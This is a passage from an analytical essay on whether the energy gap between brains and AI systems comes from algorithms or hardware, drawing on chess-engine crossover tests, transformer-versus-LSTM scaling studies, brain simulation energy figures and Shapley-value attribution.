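Hippke (2021), in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, ran an old engine on a modern computer. Hippke first chose Fritz, a leading engine of 1997, but versions that old could not connect to today's testing software. Hippke then tried Rebel 6, from a family of engines that won a world championship in 1992. Rebel lost all 1,000 games against a recent version of Stockfish, one of the strongest engines, which shows that it was weaker but not by how much. Hippke expected only one draw in about 2,200 games, based on the two engines' published ratings.

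The chess program Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much computing as Stockfish 13, from 2021, to play equally well. Over the same eight years, the speed of a good desktop processor rose about eightfold, from 10 million to 78 million chess positions a second. The software gain amounts to five doublings and the hardware gain to about three. If the two effects are separable, hardware accounts for three of the eight doublings, or about 38%.

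Hippke calculated the shares differently, using Elo ratings, in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts their results against each other. Giving Stockfish 3 eight times the computing raised its rating by 189 points. That is 50% of the 379-point gap between the versions on a rating list that compares many engines, and 30% of the 631-point gap in tests where Stockfish plays only against other versions of itself. Hippke concluded that computing explains 30–50% of progress and algorithms the rest.

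However, both gaps appear to compare the two versions on equal hardware. If so, they measure the gain from software alone, and the 189 points from hardware should be added to them, which lowers hardware's share to 33% on the first list and 23% on the second. The 631-point figure also fits poorly with the other results. If eight times the computing closes 189 points of the gap and 32 times closes all of it, the first three doublings add only 189 points and the last two would have to add 442. Extra computing usually helps less as an engine gets more of it. In the discussion under Christiano's post, Hippke put the gain from a doubling at about 300 points for very slow machines and 30 points after some ten doublings. On the 379-point list, the last two doublings would have to add only 190 points, which is more plausible.

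Hippke did not report how much Stockfish 13 gains from the same eightfold increase, so these tests do not show how algorithm and hardware interact. The games also lasted at most 30 seconds, though Hippke expected longer games to give similar results.

Software and hardware gains are hard to separate here as well. Since version 12, Stockfish has judged positions with a small neural network that its developers train in advance. That training takes a lot of computing, which isn't counted during a game, so some of the factor of 32 that appears as better software came from bigger computers. Christiano had wanted to exclude knowledge gained this way. One commenter on his post added that the network needs more memory than a 1997 PC had, in which case the table would have no rating for the new engine on the old PC.

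### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers who study language models usually measure an algorithmic improvement by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the training compute needed for the same performance. With a gain of 3, a developer can train an equally good model with a third of the FLOP. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, define the gain as a function of compute, f(C). A model trained with the old algorithm on C FLOP performs as well as one trained with the new algorithm on C / f(C) FLOP.

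Writing the gain as a function of compute, f(C), allows it to change with the amount of compute. If f(C) is constant, algorithms and compute are separable, because the new algorithm gives a small laboratory the same factor of gain as a large one. Most earlier estimates assumed that f(C) is constant and that the gains from several improvements multiply.

To test the second assumption, Gundlach and colleagues started from a small modern transformer, the type of network used in today's language models, and undid recent improvements one at a time. Each improvement gave a modest gain, such as a factor of 1.17 for a newer activation function (the rule that turns a unit's input into its output) and 1.44 for a newer way of encoding each word's position. The separate gains from changes made since the first transformers in 2017 multiplied to 3.55, but undoing all the changes at once showed a gain of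 only 1.33. When the comparison also included the move from LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), an older type that reads text one token at a time, to transformers, the separate gains multiplied to 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9.

The shortfall suggests that the parts of a modern transformer suit each other, because Gundlach and colleagues measured each change by removing it from the finished design. Suppose two parts do nothing alone but double a model's efficiency together. Removing either part halves the efficiency, so multiplying the two effects gives a factor of 4, although the real gain is 2. Gundlach and colleagues make a similar point about cars, noting that a Model T engine might do worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T. In Dally's example, by contrast, each change was added on its own to the original design, and the savings overlapped because the programmer and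 the chip designer both removed the same wasted energy.

The size of this effect is uncertain. The figures of 1.33 and 7.9 come from curves fitted to models of many sizes. Individual training runs give 2.7 and 5.9 instead. With those figures, the interaction among the changes since 2017 would be much weaker and the overall interaction somewhat stronger.

### An advantage that grows with compute

Gundlach and colleagues then trained transformers and LSTMs of different sizes to see whether the gain stays constant. They measured performance by loss, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4.

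The reason is that the two curves have different slopes. Some loss is unavoidable because nobody can predict text perfectly, and the researchers put this part at 1.9. The rest falls as a power of the training compute C:

LSTM: loss − 1.9 ∝ C^−0.067

transformer: loss − 1.9 ∝ C^−0.093

Setting the two losses equal shows that a transformer needs compute proportional to C^0.72 to match an LSTM trained with C. The compute-equivalent gain is the LSTM's compute divided by the transformer's, so it grows as C^0.28. Every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute nearly doubles the transformer's advantage. The benefit of algorithmic progress of this kind therefore depends on how much compute is available.

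By contrast, the slopes for the modern transformer and the 2017-style one were almost the same, so the improvements between them seem to help by about the same factor at every size tested.

All these models were tiny. The transformers had between 1.6 million and 29 million weights, and the LSTMs had at most 20.5 million. To estimate the gain for the much larger models of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP and added an estimate from other studies for one further improvement. They got a total gain of 3,360 since 2012, made up as follows:

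352 (LSTM to early transformer) × 3.7 (better balance between model size and data) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,360

The first two factors both depend on scale, and together they account for 88% of the logarithm of the gain. An earlier abstract of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gave a total of 6,930, about twice as large. Because the curves extend so far, making the difference between their slopes 25% smaller or larger changes the total to 485 or 35,860, even if the curves still match the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP.

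The evidence for the transformer's growing advantage is much stronger than the evidence for the figure of 3,360. The advantage appears within the experiments, where the fits are close, though better-tuned LSTMs might narrow it. The figure depends on the same straight lines continuing far beyond any LSTM the researchers trained.

### The earlier estimate of 22,000

In 2024 Anson Ho of Epoch AI and colleagues estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They fitted a statistical model to hundreds of existing language models and assumed that algorithmic progress depended only on the date. But the compute used for notable models grew about fourfold a year over the same period. Dates alone can't show whether researchers kept finding better algorithms or whether one algorithm, the transformer, became more useful as compute grew.

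Ho has largely accepted this point. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), he writes that the evidence gives considerable support to scale dependence, but criticises an earlier version of the study for "heroically extrapolating" across five orders of magnitude. He suggests that fast progress could also come from developers learning to train on better data, which he thinks better explains the past year, when models improved without much growth in training compute. Gundlach and colleagues did not test different datasets, so better data could explain part of the remaining factor of 6.5 between their total and the 22,000.

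*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines results from many benchmarks and finds faster gains in algorithmic efficiency than earlier work did, though the estimates are broadly consistent. This agreement doesn't show whether the gains are separable from compute, because both estimates rely on models that developers chose to build, and developers rarely spend a modern budget on an outdated algorithm. The historical record therefore mostly covers old algorithms with old budgets and new algorithms with modern ones, much as observations of one brain and one computer cover each algorithm only on its usual hardware.

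### Progress compared with what?

When gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on the algorithm chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models, which are transformers that use only part of their network for each token. The models' compute-equivalent gain grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at a factor of 2 when measured against ordinary transformers, so the second comparison shows no progress. The models are the same in both comparisons, and their gain over LSTMs grows because they get larger, without any new discovery.

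Treating the gain from mixture-of-experts as a constant factor of 2 is probably too simple. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites estimates of a factor of 7 at 10^22 FLOP from one study and a factor of 20 at 10^20 FLOP from another. In both studies, the gain rises with compute, so progress relative to ordinary transformers would not be zero, though it would still differ from progress relative to LSTMs.

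Forethought also cites a case in which filtering out poor training data helped when compute was scarce. The benefit shrank as compute grew, and with enough compute, not filtering at all worked best. Whether filtering looks like an algorithmic improvement therefore depends on the size of the models used to test it.

Even whether algorithms or hardware improved more can depend on the compute budget. Gundlach and colleagues compare their results with Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, which would improve hardware about 32-fold in ten years. For someone training with 10^16 FLOP, they estimate that algorithms improved only about 20-fold. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the 2023 budget they derive from the trend among notable models, they estimate that algorithms improved about a hundred times as much as hardware.

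### Did growing budgets shape the algorithms?

One response to these results is that algorithms suited to large budgets were the ones people had reason to look for. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, accept that the usual model of progress is wrong. That model multiplies algorithmic efficiency, A, by training compute, T, to get a model's capabilities:

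capabilities = A × T

As an extreme alternative, they suggest

capabilities = min(A, T) × T

where min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capabilities from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing until there is more compute. In the usual model, that last step would bring another tenfold gain.

Cunningham and colleagues then point out that the history could have another cause. Compute was growing quickly, so developers had good reason to search for algorithms that use large amounts of it, and they had the machines to test them. If compute had stayed fixed, researchers might have put the same effort into small training runs and found better algorithms for them. Academic laboratories, which have less compute, already do this to some extent.

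The two explanations predict different results if compute stops growing. If useful algorithms simply tend to need a lot of compute, progress would slow. If developers have been responding to growing budgets, they could switch to algorithms that need less. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review in which the largest past advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. That fits both explanations, because people who expect large budgets will tend to develop and test ideas at that scale. Telling them apart would take a sustained research effort on a fixed compute budget.

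The response doesn't remove the measured interaction, since a transformer's advantage over an LSTM still grows with compute. But crossover experiments can compare only algorithms that people have already found, and, as in Hooker's hardware lottery, the available hardware influenced which ones they found.

### From compute to joules

None of these experiments measured energy. Fichte and colleagues counted problems solved within a time limit, and the two machines may have drawn very different amounts of power. Hippke compared processors by how many chess positions they examine per second, which also doesn't account for power.

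Gundlach and colleagues counted FLOP, so their results concern something like the algorithmic term and leave out the energy of each operation. That energy may well differ between LSTMs and transformers. An LSTM has to process the tokens of a text in order, while a transformer can process them all at once during training, which generally keeps a GPU busier. If this lowers the energy per operation, the transformer's advantage in joules is larger than its advantage in FLOP. The researchers also note that some improvements save time and energy without changing the number of FLOP. FlashAttention, for example, reorganises how a transformer's calculations use memory, and its compute-equivalent gain is 1 however much energy it saves.

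The experiments also compare only silicon machines. Fichte and colleagues could run a 2019 solver on a 1999 PC because a current version of Linux still supports that family of Intel processors, so a compiler could translate the solver's source code into instructions for the old chip. Even then, some solvers changed rank. No compiler can translate a transformer into neurons, and the interaction between a GPU and a brain could be larger or smaller than any measured here.

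## Running brain algorithms on GPUs and AI algorithms on neurons

Two of the four cells in the table of energies are empty because nobody has run a person's brain on silicon or a language model on neurons. But researchers have simulated large pieces of cortex on computers, and people can do a computer's arithmetic in their heads, which gives some evidence about both.

The first difficulty is defining the swap. A literal port of a brain to a GPU would simulate every neuron at every moment, even where GPUs do such work badly. A re-optimised port would keep only what the task needs and could change everything else to suit the GPU. The two ports can differ enormously in energy use, so L(brain, silicon) and L(AI, neurons) have no definite values until someone chooses a port.

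A re-optimised port also needs a limit on how much the algorithm can change. If engineers kept changing the brain's algorithm until it ran well on a GPU, they might end up with something like a present-day language model, and would then be measuring the AI's algorithm a second time.

### Levels of detail

A port can copy a brain at several levels:

| Level | What the program keeps | Computation needed |
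|---|---|---|
| Ion channels | The currents through each neuron's membrane, often in many separate sections | 1.2 million FLOP per second for each section |
| Spikes | When each neuron fires | 13,000 FLOP per second for each neuron, in one simple model |
| Firing rates | The average activity of each group of neurons | A few numbers per group, however many neurons it contains |
| Input and output | Only the answers | Whatever the cheapest suitable program needs |

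The figures in the first two rows come from the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, whom Sandberg cites. They assume one-millisecond steps and leave out the synapses. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations take about 1,200 FLOP per step and Izhikevich's own model takes 13, so dropping the ion currents cuts the computation about ninetyfold. Sandberg suggests that further savings may be possible, because thinking may depend only on the brain's higher-level representations and not on billions of individual firings.

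A model of a young zebrafish gives that idea some support. When its surroundings appear to move, the fish swims to hold its position. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* describes how Liu and colleagues reproduced this response in 2024 with a network in which each unit stands for a population of neurons. They fitted the network to recordings of 3,070 neurons from 12 fish, then gave it a simulated body and later a robotic one. The network did not simulate spikes, yet both bodies held their position in moving water by sight alone. But this is a single reflex, and nobody knows whether firing rates would be enough for a more complex task such as writing an essay.

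In the bottom row, any program that gives the same answers as the brain counts as a port of the brain. L(brain, silicon) then equals L(AI, silicon) for the best possible AI, and the algorithm's contribution to the gap on silicon disappears by definition.

### The energy of a simulated synaptic event

Most energy measurements are for the second level, spikes, and many of them use the same model, a simulation of the cortex beneath one square millimetre of brain surface that Potjans and Diesmann published in 2014. It has 77,169 neurons and about 300 million synapses. Each neuron adds up its inputs, leaks some of the total away and fires when the total reaches a threshold. Ten seconds of simulated activity contain about 9.6 billion synaptic events, so dividing the energy used to simulate them by that number gives the energy per event.

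In *GPUs Outperform Current HPC and Neuromorphic Solutions in Terms of Speed*, Knight and Nowotny (2018) ran the model on several GPUs and measured power at the mains socket. A low-power Jetson TX2 used 0.30 microjoules per synaptic event, and an older data-centre GPU used 1.08. They had no socket readings for the newer Tesla V100, so they estimated 0.47.

*Performance Comparison of the Digital Neuromorphic Hardware SpiNNaker* (van Albada et al., 2018) estimates the brain's energy per synaptic event by dividing the cortex's power by its number of synaptic events per second. It assumes 0.15 watts for 200 million cortical neurons with 10,000 synapses each. The result is 19 femtojoules (quadrillionths of a joule) per event if neurons spike 4 times a second, and about 760 if they spike 0.1 times a second, as some recordings suggest. These figures include the brain's upkeep, just as the socket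 measurements include a computer's idle power.

Senk, Kurth and colleagues (2025), in *Constructive community race*, collected later results for the same model. The table compares some of them with the brain's range:

| Machine | Year | Energy per synaptic event | Multiple of the brain's energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster of ordinary processors | 2018 | 5.8 µJ | 8 million to 300 million |
| Tesla V100 GPU (estimate) | 2018 | 0.47 µJ | 600,000 to 25 million |
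| Jetson TX2 GPU | 2018 | 0.30 µJ | 400,000 to 16 million |
| RTX 4090 GPU | 2023 | 0.074 µJ | 100,000 to 4 million |
| 35 reprogrammable chips | 2023 | 0.048 µJ | 60,000 to 2.5 million |

Better chips explain only part of the roughly 120-fold fall in energy between the first row and the last. Results from SpiNNaker, a neuromorphic machine and a third kind of substrate, show how much software can matter. Van Albada and colleagues measured 5.9 microjoules per event on it. Their software put only 80 neurons on each processor core and ran 20 times slower than real time, so the machine's background power was spread over few events. A year later, *Real-time cortical simulation on neuromorphic hardware* reported running the model in real time on the same kind of chip. Senk and colleagues list that version at 0.6 microjoules per event, about a tenth of the energy for simulating the same neurons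 and synapses.

A crossover experiment could separate the software's share of the progress from the hardware's, but Senk and colleagues found that versions of one simulator released only a few years ago are hard to run on recent machines.

At the 2023 GPU figure of 74 nanojoules per event, simulating a whole brain with 10^14 synapses and one spike per neuron per second would take roughly 7.4 megawatts, or 370,000 times the brain's 20 watts. This optimistically assumes that the energy per event stays the same when thousands of GPUs have to exchange spikes. An older estimate, which appears in *Real-time million-synapse simulation of rat barrel cortex*, is far higher, at about 10 gigawatts for simulating the human cortex in real time on supercomputers.

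### Mouse and human simulations in 2025 and 2026

In November 2025 Kuriyama and colleagues presented a much larger simulation, run on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, of the whole mouse cortex, with 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. It models ion channels and divides each neuron into many compartments, according to the Allen Institute's *one of worlds most detailed virtual brain simulations*. Simulating one second of activity took about 32 seconds, according to *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025).

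Fugaku draws roughly 30 megawatts at full load, and the simulation used more than 90% of its nodes. If those nodes ran near full power, each simulated second used about 900 million joules. By van Albada and colleagues' figures, 9 million cortical neurons use about 0.007 joules per second. The simulation would therefore have used around 100 billion times as much energy as the biological neurons, compared with 100,000 to 4 million times as much for the simple neurons simulated on a 2023 GPU.

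Most of the difference probably comes from the level of detail. The simulation ran at an estimated 7.31 × 10^15 FLOP/s and took 32 seconds to simulate one second, which is about 2.6 × 10^10 FLOP per neuron per simulated second. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* estimates only 0.3 to 4 million FLOP for a mouse neuron modelled as a single point or as five compartments, which is 6,500 to 87,000 times less.

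*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a human-scale simulation with much simpler neurons. It has 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses and runs on 18,432 nodes of the Chinese supercomputer LineShine. The paper reports the simulation's speed and memory use but not its energy use. The simulation sustained 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s, about 1% of the nodes' peak. One reason is that the messages carrying spikes average 357 bytes, while the computer's network is efficient only with messages of several thousand bytes. The processors also spend much of their time fetching scattered synapses from memory and do little arithmetic on each.

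Feng and colleagues therefore redesigned the program. It bundles spikes going the same way and uses the natural delays between brain regions to send some spikes early. It can also recreate synapses from a random seed each time a neuron fires instead of storing them. In a smaller test, this and a more compact index cut memory use to 21.8% of the original. The new program still simulates the same spiking neurons, but Feng and colleagues re-optimised almost everything about how the computer handles them.

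### Activity without competence

Recreating synapses from a seed works only because the simulated brain has learned nothing. Its connection strengths are random draws from a distribution and never change. A person's skills and memories depend on the strengths of particular synapses, which a program would have to store. Learning would also require more computation. Van Albada and colleagues cite tests in which a simple learning rule cut the number of neurons each SpiNNaker core could handle by a factor of 2.5 to 7.

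None of these large simulations performs a task. The mouse cortex is simulated in a resting state, and Feng and colleagues aimed to reproduce resting activity in healthy and epileptic brains. The square-millimetre model is judged by whether its firing rates, their irregularity and the correlations between neurons match a reference simulation. Knight said in 2018 that the largest supercomputers were approaching the raw power needed to simulate a human brain, but that the understanding needed to build the model was a long way off (Vowles, 2018, *Computer hardware originally designed for 3D games could hold the key*). Feng and colleagues have since run a simulation the size of a human brain, but that understanding is still a long way off.

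Even reproducing the statistics of the network's activity doesn't require simulating every neuron and synapse. Senk and colleagues note that giving every synapse in a population the same strength leaves the correlation measures unchanged. A mean-field theory, which describes whole populations with a few equations, predicts the averages and correlations of their activity without simulating any individual neuron. If the task were only to match those statistics, a version re-optimised for the new hardware could do it with a tiny fraction of the energy.

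74 nanojoules is a sound measurement of the energy needed to simulate a synaptic event in a particular way. Converting it to energy per task requires assuming that a simulation with the right synapses could do the task, and that nothing simpler could.

### A thousand brains on a thousand GPUs

Jacob Cannell's essay *Brain Efficiency* considers a looser port, an artificial neural network with as many weights as a brain has synapses. Cannell estimates the energy needed to move those weights from memory to a GPU's arithmetic circuits. The weights hold about 10^15 bits, the distance is about 3 centimetres (3 × 10^7 nanometres), and moving one bit one nanometre takes about 10^-19 joules:

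10^15 × 3 × 10^7 × 10^-19 = 3,000 joules

Reading every weight once takes 3 kilojoules. At 100 steps a second, with every weight read at each step, that comes to 300 kilowatts, or 15,000 times the brain's 20 watts.

Cannell thought one 2021 GPU could do the arithmetic for one brain at the brain's slow pace, but holding the weights would take about 1,000 GPUs. (The largest GPU in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* has 288 gigabytes of memory, so about 430 of them would now be enough.) Running only one brain would leave nearly all of the 1,000 GPUs' arithmetic circuits idle. The same GPUs could instead run 1,000 copies of the network together, using each weight for all the copies each time they read it from memory. Cannell puts the total power at about a megawatt, or 1 kilowatt per copy, which is only 50 times the brain's power.

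The 300 kilowatts cover only reading the weights, while the megawatt covers everything the GPUs do. The reading power per copy falls from 300 kilowatts to 300 watts. The chips and the network are the same in both cases, so the whole thousandfold saving comes from the order in which the GPUs do the work. Chatbot companies get the same kind of saving by batching their users' requests.

Another schedule would take advantage of the brain's silence. If each neuron fires about once a second, only 1% of neurons fire in any hundredth of a second, and a program could read just the weights leading out of those. The table shows the power needed for reading weights if the copies fire independently and skipping the rest adds no overhead:

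| | One copy | 1,000 copies together |
|---|---|---|
| Read every weight at every step | 300 kW | 0.3 kW per copy |
| Read only the weights of neurons that fired | 3 kW | 0.3 kW per copy |

Skipping silent neurons saves a factor of 100 when running one copy but almost nothing when running 1,000, because nearly every neuron has fired in at least one copy. Sharing reads across the 1,000 copies saves a factor of 1,000 without skipping but only 10 with it. The two savings overlap, as they did in Dally's memory example, because both methods avoid some of the same reads.

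Cannell's estimate of one kilowatt is probably optimistic for ordinary GPUs. At 5 bits per weight, the network has 2 × 10^14 weights, and using them all 100 times a second takes 2 × 10^16 multiply-adds a second for each copy. No GPU in 2021 was that fast. One GPU per copy is enough only if the program also skips the arithmetic for silent synapses, which GPUs do poorly.

The 1,000 copies would also have to share one set of memories and skills. If each learned from its own experience by changing its weights, the GPUs would have to store and read separate weights for each, and the saving would shrink. A brain doesn't have this problem because its weights stay in the synapses and only the neurons' outputs travel. Cannell estimates that a brain therefore moves about 10,000 times less data. Dividing 300 kilowatts by 10,000 gives 30 watts, close to what a brain uses.

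### Long multiplication in the head

The other empty cell is for an AI's algorithm running on neurons. Mental arithmetic is the simplest example of a brain running a computer's algorithm. If someone takes three minutes to multiply two four-digit numbers without paper, their brain uses 3,600 joules. By Dally's figures for an older chip, the multiplication takes 3.7 picojoules and handling the instruction takes about 30, so the brain uses roughly 100 trillion times as much energy. This comparison favours the chip because it ignores the rest of the computer, but even a 100-watt desktop that took a millisecond would use only 0.1 joules.

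The calculator uses less energy than the brain partly because it needs far fewer steps, since a brain fires about 10^13 spikes in three minutes. Neurons also aren't more energy-efficient than the chip's parts here. Sandberg cites an estimate that one spike uses about 10^-10 joules, three times the energy of the chip's entire multiplication.

Nearly all of the brain's activity during those three minutes supports a general-purpose mind that can hold digits in memory, recall times tables and keep track of its place. The brain is emulating a calculator, much as a GPU running a program like Feng and colleagues' would be emulating neurons. In both cases the emulation takes a lot of computation for each step of the original.

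Neurons wired for a specific calculation would do it much more efficiently than a person does in their head. Sandberg has no doubt that someone could wire neurons to sort or add up a list quickly. A binary circuit that multiplies two four-digit numbers needs roughly 1,000 logic gates. If one neuron could replace each gate and fired at most once, the spikes would use about 10^-7 joules. That is about 3,000 times what the chip uses, but tens of billions of times less than a person uses to multiply the numbers mentally. Real neurons are noisy, so a working circuit would need spare neurons and use more energy.

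A person and a neural circuit can multiply by the same method, so both are literal ports in a sense. But the person works through the steps mentally, while the circuit runs them directly on cells, so choosing a literal port doesn't determine how much energy the multiplication uses.

### Transformers made of neurons and astrocytes

Running a language model on neurons would take more than multiplication. Transformers use attention, which compares the current token with the earlier ones and averages them, weighting each by how well it matches. Neurons can plausibly compute weighted sums, but it is less clear how they would keep the earlier tokens available or divide each weight by the total so that the weights add up to one.

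In *Building Transformers from Neurons and Astrocytes* (2023), Leo Kozachkov, Ksenia Kastanenka and Dmitry Krotov proposed that astrocytes could help neurons compute a transformer's attention. Astrocytes are star-shaped brain cells that don't fire spikes but wrap around synapses and respond to them, and a single astrocyte can touch hundreds of thousands of synapses. In the proposal, synapses between two layers of neurons change strength as each token arrives, which stores a record of the sequence, while the astrocyte keeps a running total of the same activity. When the network later retrieves something from that record, the astrocyte uses the total to scale all the synapses together, which performs the division that attention requires.

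This is a re-optimised port, since it replaces the transformer's exact comparison with an approximation that synapses can store. The mathematics gives good reason to think that cells with these properties could carry out attention. It doesn't show that real astrocytes work this way, and the researchers tested the idea in computer simulations rather than in tissue. The work also doesn't explain how the cells would acquire a language model's weights, and it includes no energy figure.

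A typical chatbot query takes about 10^14 FLOP, or 5 × 10^13 multiply-adds. If the scheme worked and each multiply-add took one synaptic event, at 19 to 760 femtojoules, the reply would take roughly 1 to 38 joules, far less than the 1,080 joules it takes in a data centre. But a single spike can't carry a graded number very precisely. If each value took 100 spikes, the reply would take 100 to 3,800 joules, and the advantage could vanish. Many astrocyte signals also last for seconds, and a slower reply means more energy spent keeping the tissue alive.

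Living neurons in a dish already compute in a loose sense. In 2022, researchers at Cortical Labs connected about 800,000 neurons to the video game Pong and reported that the cells' play improved with feedback. The cells would need about a quarter of a milliwatt at the 0.3 watts per billion neurons that van Albada and colleagues use for mammalian brains. The company says a rack of 30 of its later machines draws 850 to 1,000 watts, or about 30 watts per machine. Almost all of that must go to electronics and life support. Neither figure measures energy per task, and the cells weren't running an AI's algorithm. Nobody appears to have measured how much energy cultured neurons would use to run one.

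### Bounds on the empty cells

The chatbot query offers a way to compare these ports. The table assumes that every port could do the task and that a living brain and a ported one would both need five minutes:

| Pair | Port | Energy | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain's algorithm on neurons | None | 6,000 J | 3.8 |
| AI's algorithm on silicon | None | 1,080 J | 3.0 |
| Brain's algorithm on silicon | Simulated spikes at 74 nJ per event | 2.2 × 10^9 J | 9.3 |
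| Brain's algorithm on silicon | Cannell's network, one of 1,000 copies | 3 × 10^5 J | 5.5 |
| AI's algorithm on neurons | One synaptic event per multiply-add | 1 to 38 J | 0 to 1.6 |
| AI's algorithm on neurons | Multiplying circuits made of neurons | 10^7 J | 7 |
| AI's algorithm on neurons | A person doing the sums mentally | 4 × 10^17 J | 17.6 |

Only the last row gives a true upper bound, because a person with enough paper for the intermediate results could in principle carry out any computation. At three minutes per operation, this computation would take about 570 million years. The other rows depend on ports that nobody has shown to work. A spiking simulation, for example, may lack something the task needs, in which case a working port could use more energy than the simulation does.

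Lower bounds are just as loose. Sandberg cites a study of model neurons that lose about one bit of information per spike. At 10^11 spikes a second and the Landauer limit at body temperature, a computer that copied those dynamics by ordinary irreversible steps would need at least 3 × 10^-10 watts, or about 10^-7 joules over five minutes. That is 16 orders of magnitude less energy than the spiking simulation. A port that copied only the brain's answers could avoid even this limit, because it wouldn't have to reproduce the spikes.

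The sign of the interaction also depends on how the algorithms are ported. With Cannell's shared network and one synaptic event per multiply-add, at the low end of its range, the interaction is 3.0 + 3.8 − 5.5 − 0, or +1.3 orders of magnitude. With simulated spikes and neural multiplying circuits, it is 3.0 + 3.8 − 9.3 − 7, or −9.5.

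## Divisions that answer a definite question

Even if experimenters could fill in all four cells for a brain and a computer, people could still divide the gap in several ways. A programmer with one machine, a buyer choosing between two and a historian sharing out credit all need different comparisons. The invented energies from earlier show how much the results can differ. In orders of magnitude, the brain's algorithm uses 2 on neurons and 8 on silicon, and the AI's algorithm uses 9 on neurons and 5 on silicon. The gap between the brain on neurons and the AI on silicon is therefore 3.

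| Division | Question it answers | Energies it needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same algorithm on two machines | What happens if this program moves? | Two | Going to silicon adds 6 for the brain's algorithm and −4 for the AI's |
| Two algorithms on the same machine | Which program should this machine run? | Two | Going to the AI's algorithm adds 7 on neurons and −3 on silicon |
| One change from today's system | What is worth changing on its own? | Three | Going to neurons adds 4; going to the brain's algorithm adds 3 |
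| Each machine with its best algorithm | Which machine is better if any software is available? | The lowest on each machine | Substrate 3 |
| Each algorithm with its best machine | Which algorithm is better if any machine is available? | The lowest for each algorithm | Algorithm 3 |
| Average over both orders | What is a fair way to share the credit? | All four | Substrate 1, algorithm 2 |
| Separate effects and interaction | What does each change do alone, and what takes both? | All four | Substrate 6, algorithm 7, interaction −10 |

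### Changing one thing

Comparisons that hold either the algorithm or the machine fixed are the easiest to make, because they need only two energy figures, which researchers can often measure. Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do the Joules Go?*, measured 46 AI models on Nvidia's H100 and its successor, the B200. On a B200, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion weights used less than a third of the energy per token of an ordinary model with 32 billion. That helps a B200's owner choose between them, but only if they answer equally well in a similar number of tokens. Otherwise, lower energy per token may not mean lower energy for the same task.

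The effect of lower numerical precision on energy use also depends on how busy the machine is. Chung and colleagues found that switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers raised energy use in all seven comparisons with batches of 8 to 16 requests, by a median of 30%. With batches of 65 to 256, it lowered energy use in 11 of 12 comparisons, by a median of 11%.

These comparisons mislead when someone applies a hardware result to a different algorithm, or an algorithm result to different hardware. In the invented case, a researcher who tested only the brain's algorithm would find that neurons use a millionth of the energy silicon does. But moving the AI's algorithm from silicon to neurons would raise its energy use 10,000-fold.

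An engineer who wants to improve today's system, which runs the AI's algorithm on silicon, has the more specific question of how much energy changing the algorithm or the hardware alone would save. Answering it requires the energies of the current system and the two crossed pairs, but not the brain's own. In the invented case, neither change is worth making alone, but making both saves energy.

### Giving each machine its best algorithm

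For a buyer who can install any software, the sensible comparison is between the lowest energy each machine can reach, because a badly matched program can be replaced. Of the two algorithms in the invented case, the brain's needs less energy on neurons, at 2, and the AI's needs less on silicon, at 5. The difference is 3, so by this comparison the whole gap is due to the substrate.

Someone choosing an algorithm, with any machine available, would instead compare the lowest energy for each algorithm. The brain's algorithm does best on neurons, at 2, and the AI's does best on silicon, at 5, so they would attribute the same 3 orders of magnitude to the algorithm. Both answers are correct, but they can't be shares of one gap, because they add up to 6 orders of magnitude and the whole gap is 3. Each comparison changes both the algorithm and the substrate, but attributes the whole difference to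 whichever one the person is choosing.

Chung and colleagues used a limited version of this method. They kept the model fixed and, for each chip, chose the number of GPUs and the batch size that used the least energy within a limit on delay. Under a tight limit, one model used less energy on two H100s than on a single B200. Using the same settings for both chips would have hidden this.

The data are hard to get because the energies of a living brain and a working computer are enough only if each already runs the best algorithm for its substrate, and nobody knows whether they do. Suppose a programmer found an algorithm that ran on silicon at 4 instead of 5. The gap between today's computer and the brain would then divide into 1 order of magnitude that better software could save on existing chips and 2 that would remain. This division is useful, and its parts add up to the gap. But the remainder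 would shrink whenever somebody found a better program, so it depends on the best software known so far as well as on the substrate.

### Averaging over both orders

Averaging over the two orders gives shares that add up and don't depend on which swap comes first. The substrate's credits, 6 and −4, average to 1, and the algorithm's, 7 and −3, average to 2. This average is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation.

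Researchers already use this method to divide credit for progress in AI. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) fitted a formula that predicts an image classifier's accuracy from its year, training compute and amount of training data. They then averaged each factor's contribution over all six orders in which the three factors can be changed. This credited algorithms with 65% of the improvement from AlexNet to the later ResNet-50, but only 25% of the improvement between two more recent networks. The shares barely changed when they expressed accuracy as odds.

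The case for the Shapley value rests on four conditions, which Feinberg sets out in lecture notes. The credits must add up to the total. Two factors that contribute equally to every combination must get equal credit. A factor that never makes a difference must get no credit. If one problem is the sum of two others, each factor's credit must be the sum of its credits in those two.

These conditions leave only one possible answer, and the invented case shows why. Its effects are the sum of three simpler problems:

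- Changing the substrate adds 6, and changing the algorithm does nothing.
- Changing the algorithm adds 7, and changing the substrate does nothing.
- Neither change does anything alone, but the two together add −10.

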